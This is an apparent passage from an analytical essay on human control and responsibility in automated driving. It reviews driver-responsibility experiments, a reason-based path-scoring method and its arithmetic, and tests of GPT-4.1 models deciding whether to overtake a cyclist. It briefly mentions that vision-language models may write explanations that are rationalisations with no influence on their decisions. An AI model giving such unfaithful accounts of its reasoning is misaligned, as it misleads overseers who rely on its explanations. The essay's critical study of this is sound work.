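Participants felt responsible for the driving in both modes. The average rating was slightly lower with traded control, but the difference could easily be due to chance (b = −0.28 on the ten-point scale, p = 0.21). Neither frequent takeovers nor large departures from the automation's path predicted a sense of responsibility, although the researchers had expected both to be associated with it.

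With only 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a small difference. The researchers had also told participants beforehand that they would have to intervene. They think this was enough for participants to accept responsibility, even though the system might limit their ability to exercise it. They see this as similar to the finding by Beckers and colleagues that people blame drivers for crashes the drivers could not reasonably avoid. If the researchers are right, drivers may apply the same unfair standard to themselves.

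This complicates the second part of tracing. A carmaker could fulfil it just by displaying a message that the driver is responsible, and surveys might then find that drivers agree, but the message would not make them any better able to step in. Such a message resembles the disclaimers that Calvert and colleagues criticised in 2020, except that here the drivers had apparently accepted it.

The written comments suggest that participants' sense of responsibility varied within a drive. Participants reported feeling more responsible while overtaking or when they distrusted the car, and less so on a straight, empty road. One felt less responsible when shared control seemed to force a move on them, and another when traded control let them leave the wheel alone. These comments come from a few people, and the two researchers who classified them initially agreed on only 38 of 57 items, so they are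 better treated as ideas for another experiment than as findings. A single rating for a whole drive would have hidden such changes. The statement participants rated also did not specify whether "responsibility" meant moral responsibility, a duty to supervise or having caused what the car did.

### What behaviour leaves out

Suryana concludes from the two studies that behavioural data can capture parts of tracking in particular events, but that tracing "cannot be inferred from behaviour alone". These data are the forces on the wheel, reaction times and interventions that a car or simulator can record. To assess tracing, a researcher also needs to know how drivers understood their role.

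The claim about tracking goes further than the experiment justifies. Only one of the predicted links held up, and it connected the drivers' behaviour with a feeling, not with whether the car responded to anyone's reasons. There is still a good argument for a more modest claim. When a driver and the automation are working against each other, the automation is not following the driver's immediate intention at that moment, and this is visible in the data regardless of how the driver felt.

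The claim about tracing, by contrast, is weak as an experimental finding, since it rests largely on two predictions that failed in a small sample. But it hardly depends on the experiment, because tracing concerns what somebody understood, and the same behaviour is compatible with very different states of mind. If a driver leaves the wheel alone while the car heads for a lorry, the force on the wheel is zero whether the driver believes the car will brake, knows it might not and is taking a chance, or has fainted.

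The records that investigators recover after a crash have the same limitation. The interviews may help explain why the eleven drivers in NHTSA's detailed Tesla data had their hands on the wheel and still did not respond. Some owners keep a hand on the wheel mainly because the car warns them if they don't, so investigators can learn little from the sensor's record about whether drivers were paying attention, and even less about whether they knew what the car would do next.

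Better recorders could help investigators assess tracking. If a car stored both the steering its software requested and the force the driver applied, investigators could work out whether the two conflicted, for how long, and whether the automation gave way. That could clear a driver who had tried to steer away and met resistance. The planned UN guidelines cover the software's requests, but investigators would also need a record of the driver's force on the wheel.

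A driver's behaviour over a longer period can be some evidence of what they understand. If a driver has taken over before every stop sign for three months, they almost certainly know that the car does not stop for them, and if they fail to take over one evening, it looks like a lapse of attention. McGee's strikeouts were useful for the same reason. A recorder that keeps only the last few seconds before an impact would lose this history.

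None of these records covers the designers, whose decisions affected how hard the steering wheel pulled and when the automation disengaged. Even a perfect record of the drive would not show what the designers had understood.

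## Scoring a vehicle's decisions while it drives

Automated cars usually plan a path before following it, so software can compare the plan with human reasons while there is still time to change it. The Delft researchers developed such a check after criticising earlier evaluations for relying on crashes and hypothetical cases. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Based Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) scores each path a car could take by how well it serves a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist. The method covers tracking but not tracing.

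The test case comes from a video of a Tesla on FSD Beta. The car stayed behind a cyclist on a road with double solid yellow lines, which forbid overtaking, while a human driver ahead overtook anyway. In the simulated version, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h, about walking pace, on a rural road with two 3.5-metre lanes, a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. The policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants to be safe and comfortable.

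### Turning reasons into numbers

Each person's score runs from 0 (completely dissatisfied) to 1 (fully satisfied). It stays at 1 until the car passes some limit, then falls exponentially.

| Reason | Score is 1 while | Score beyond that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker: obeying the lane rule | The car is on its own side | e^(−0.2 × metres over the centre line) |
| Driver: saving time | The car has not followed closely for longer than the driver tolerates | e^(−0.2 × extra seconds) |
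| Cyclist: safety | The car is beyond the distance that feels safe | e^(−0.2 × metres too close) |
| Cyclist: comfort | The car has not followed closely for longer than the cyclist tolerates | e^(−0.2 × extra seconds) |

The cyclist's overall score is safety multiplied by comfort. In an earlier study by much the same team, *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) gave values for the limits. They assumed that a driver tolerates 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist and a cyclist tolerates 5 seconds with a car within 8 metres.

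In that study, the software checked the scores continuously and looked for a new path as soon as anyone's score fell below 0.7. The driver's score reaches 0.7 after about 11.8 seconds of close following, according to the formula. In the simulation, the driver's score triggered a new plan at 11.5 seconds. The car crossed the centre line, overtook the cyclist and reached its destination after 18 seconds. Without the check, it stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds.

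The planning software normally treats a forbidden lane much like an obstacle, but after a trigger it can temporarily lower the penalty for entering one. In effect, a driver who had been impatient for less than two seconds could get a traffic rule relaxed. Under the rule Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed, the law would have taken priority over the driver's hurry, because the law is the more distant reason. The scoring method does not rank reasons this way, and any of the three people can trigger a new plan.

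The threshold also causes problems during overtaking. With these limits, the cyclist's score falls below 0.7 whenever the car is within about 6.2 metres, so any pass on an ordinary two-lane road would trigger another search halfway through. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold can be too high or too low, and they leave setting it with data from real people to future work.

### Four paths and one total

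Once a score falls below 0.7, the newer method compares several candidate paths. The total for a path T is

S(T) = B(w) × [w₁F₁(T) + w₂F₂(T) + w₃F₃(T)]

F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the policymaker's, driver's and cyclist's average scores over the whole path. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, which add up to 1, set how much each person counts. B is a "balance function" that lowers the total when the weights are unequal. The path with the highest total best matches the three people's reasons.

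| Path | What the car does | Rank with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overtakes with a small gap | Highest |
| 2 | Overtakes with a medium gap | In between |
| 3 | Overtakes with a large gap, going furthest into the oncoming lane | In between |
| 4 | Stays behind the cyclist | Lowest |

With other weights, path 1 did best when the driver counted most, path 3 when the cyclist did, and path 4 when the policymaker did. Suryana and colleagues also found that a small change in the weights could abruptly change which path was chosen.

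For example, suppose the small-gap path scores 0.9 for the policymaker, 0.9 for the driver and 0.4 for the cyclist, while the large-gap path scores 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5. With equal weights, the small-gap path has the higher total, 0.73 to 0.70. If the cyclist's weight rises and the other two share the rest equally, the large-gap path scores higher once the cyclist's weight passes 0.5, so a designer who changed that weight from 0.49 to 0.51 would change the car's path.

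### What the balance function does

The balance function is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone. It multiplies two terms, and both equal 1 when the weights are equal:

B = (1 − D) × M

D is the root-mean-square difference between the actual weights and equal shares, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared equal shares. M is the smallest weight divided by an equal share. For a policymaker's weight of 0.2, a driver's of 0.6 and a cyclist's of 0.2:

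- the weights differ from one third by −0.133, 0.267 and −0.133, which gives a root-mean-square difference of 0.189;
- dividing that by 0.577 gives D = 0.327;
- M = 0.2 ÷ 0.333 = 0.6;
- B = (1 − 0.327) × 0.6 = 0.404.

The researchers report 0.487 for these weights. Suryana's dissertation, which includes the study as a chapter, prints the same formula and the same number. Without the division by 0.577, the formula gives the reported value, since (1 − 0.189) × 0.6 ≈ 0.487. The researchers therefore probably left out that division when they calculated B.

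The mismatch does not affect the ranking of the four paths, because B is 1 when the weights are equal. It would not affect the ranking with other weights either, because B depends only on the weights and so multiplies all four totals by the same number.

This is a more serious problem than the arithmetic. If a designer gave the cyclist a weight of 0.01, every total would fall sharply, but the car would still choose as though the cyclist hardly mattered. The fall affects the choice only if the weight is exactly zero, because then every total is zero and the method cannot choose. Suryana suggests that designers who want strict obedience to traffic rules may sometimes have to adjust the balance function as well as the weights. With this formula, adjusting the balance function would not change the car's choice. It could help designers compare sets of weights, but only before the car drives.

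### Why the narrowest pass came first

Oddly, a method designed to include the cyclist's reasons gives the best score to the path that passes closest to the cyclist. The functions largely explain this, assuming the path scores use the same 8-metre limit as the earlier study.

A car passing 1 metre from the cyclist gets a safety score of 0.25, and one passing at 2 metres gets 0.30. But the extra metre also takes the car further into the oncoming lane. If it was already 1 metre over the line, the policymaker's score falls from 0.82 to 0.67. With equal weights, the policymaker loses nearly three times as much as the cyclist gains. On a 7-metre road, once the car has crossed the line, giving the cyclist more room always lowers the policymaker's score by more than it raises the cyclist's.

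An 8-metre limit makes sense for a car following a cyclist. But when the car is alongside, every possible pass falls at the bottom of the curve, so a frightening pass and a considerate one get nearly the same safety score. A car touching the cyclist would still score 0.20, although the planner rules out collisions separately.

Suryana says that the framework does not endorse breaking traffic rules and only reveals tensions between people's reasons. That is fair, but the dissertation also concludes that overtaking with minimal clearance satisfied tracking better than staying behind did. This follows only if the functions describe the three people's reasons well, and each function is open to doubt. The policymaker's function penalises a metre over the line equally whether the road is empty or a lorry is approaching, although the line is presumably there in large part to prevent head-on collisions.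 Suryana also notes that police may treat crossing the line as legal or illegal, with no degrees in between. The driver's function measures impatience and leaves out any wish not to hurt the cyclist.

The same researchers had better evidence about priorities. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry. The experts consistently put safety first and were more flexible about traffic rules. The researchers also adopted Veluwenkamp's definition of reasons as facts that justify an action, and a driver running out of patience is not obviously such a fact.

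The main comparison of the four paths gave all three people equal weight, which doesn't reflect the experts' priorities. Suryana writes in the concluding chapter that the safety of vulnerable road users "consistently received the highest weight" in safety-critical interactions. A car that followed the experts' priorities might well have chosen the wide pass.

### Giving reasons to a language model

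Candidate paths are easiest to score when separate parts of a car's software detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path, because the evaluator can see the alternatives. An end-to-end system turns sensor data into a driving decision without readable steps in between. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can write an explanation of its decision, but researchers have shown that such explanations may be rationalisations that had no influence on the decision.

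Suryana writes that path scoring could also work with end-to-end systems, but the same group wrote in a later article that it depends on intermediate steps such systems do not expose. Both claims can be right, because an evaluator can score the path any system produces, but the score does not show whether the reasons influenced that path.

The later article, *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026), tests for this by comparing models' answers with and without a statement of human reasons. The researchers gave three OpenAI models a picture of a similar overtaking scene and a written description of the traffic, then asked each model whether to overtake. The statement covered 13 kinds of reason from the expert interviews, including safety, legality, comfort and fairness, and always put avoiding physical harm first. The researchers treated overtaking as the reference answer because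 a clear majority of the experts had recommended it.

The table shows how many times out of 30 each model chose to overtake when the road was clear and the car had followed the cyclist for 24 seconds.

| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Human reasons, reasoning step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Human reasons, comparing both options | 30 | 25 | 11 |

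The larger models clearly made different decisions when given the reasons. But the researchers always gave all 13 together, along with principles for settling conflicts between them, so the experiment cannot show which reason mattered. They also didn't compare the results with those from an equally long text about something else. The models may have responded to the reasons or taken the whole passage as permission to break a rule.

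In the second stage, the researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to compare both options and added an oncoming car to the picture. They varied the time before a collision with that car, how long the car had followed the cyclist, whether another vehicle was behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry and how long the model's explanation could be. They ran each of the 120 combinations 30 times. They then estimated how each change affected the probability of overtaking, compared with a baseline of the shortest times, no vehicle behind, no hurry and no limit on the explanation's length.

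| Condition | Estimated probability of overtaking |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 12.4% |
| Time to collision 8.5 seconds instead of 1.7 | 74.3% |
| Another vehicle behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds behind the cyclist instead of 12 | 11.9% (no significant effect) |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

The response to the oncoming car is what a careful person would want. The response to the passenger's hurry goes against the passenger's reason, though a cautious designer might prefer it. The time spent behind the cyclist made no detectable difference, even though it determines the driver's score and the cyclist's comfort score in the path-scoring method.

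The length of the explanation had the largest effect, although it is not a human reason for driving one way or another. In the first stage, with an oncoming car 8.5 seconds from collision, the model overtook in 93 percent of runs when it could write freely and in none when it had to be brief. On a clear road the effect was reversed, and the model overtook in 77 percent of runs when it could write freely and in 97 percent when it had to be brief.

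Those figures also mean that, when the model could write freely, it overtook more often with a car approaching than with the oncoming lane empty. Suryana and colleagues describe the 93 percent as strong alignment with expert judgement and cite it as a reason for using these instructions in the second stage. But the experts judged a scene with an empty oncoming lane, so their recommendation is a poor guide to what a car should do when another is approaching.

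The freely written answer in that case also took almost 20 seconds on average, far too long for a decision about a car 8.5 seconds away. When the researchers let the model control a simulated car, they limited it to brief explanations. It sensibly overtook on the clear road and stayed behind when a car was coming, but this did not test freely written answers, where most of the variation had appeared. The researchers left out newer models such as GPT-5.2 because of cost and access, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

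The article's abstract describes the method as a test of whether reasons "causally influence" decisions, but its discussion disclaims any causal relationship. Because the researchers controlled when the text was present, the experiment does show that adding it changed the model's answers, but not that the model weighed the reasons as instructed.

### Scores as evidence after a crash

The evidence for both methods comes from simulations and tests of language models, and Suryana leaves trials of path scoring in real vehicles to future work. Suryana suggests that the scores could make a car's decisions easier to examine, for example when regulators decide whether to approve the car. Stored scores could also make those decisions easier to examine after a crash, although the researchers have not tested this.

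Suppose a car clips a cyclist while overtaking with a small gap. A record of scores could supplement ordinary crash-recorder data by showing that the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.8 seconds, that the software then compared four paths, and that the wide pass scored 0.03 worse than the chosen path. An investigator could rerun the comparison with a higher weight for the cyclist and see whether the car would have left more room. Without such a record, investigators usually have to reconstruct what the car would have done.

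If the car also saved its scores from uneventful trips, investigators could find out how often it had passed cyclists just as closely without hitting anyone. Calvert and colleagues had no such records when they studied the three American crashes.

The record would show which reasons the system weighed only if the planner used the scores to choose its path. If separate software only monitored the planner, the record would show how well the chosen path matched the three functions but not why the planner chose it. Suryana proposes inferring the weights from the choice, but this gives only a range of possible weights. In the invented example, any weight below 0.5 for the cyclist leads to the same narrow pass.

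The accuracy of the scores also depends on the car's perception. If Uber's car in Tempe had scored its plans, it might not have calculated a pedestrian's score, because it never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. The record could have shown near-perfect alignment until about a second before the car hit her.

A high score would not show that the weights or functions were justified. A company could shorten the cyclist's safe distance from 8 metres to 1, and the log would then record full marks for safety on every pass with more than a metre's clearance. To judge whether 1 metre was acceptable, an investigator would need evidence about cyclists and an argument about how much their comfort should count against a driver's time.

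The record would be even less informative about tracing. If the log shows that each person had a weight of one third, those weights could have come from months of careful debate or from an engineer who kept the default setting. Even if the log named whoever approved the weights, that person might have chosen equal ones because they sounded fair, without working out that these functions would favour the narrowest pass.
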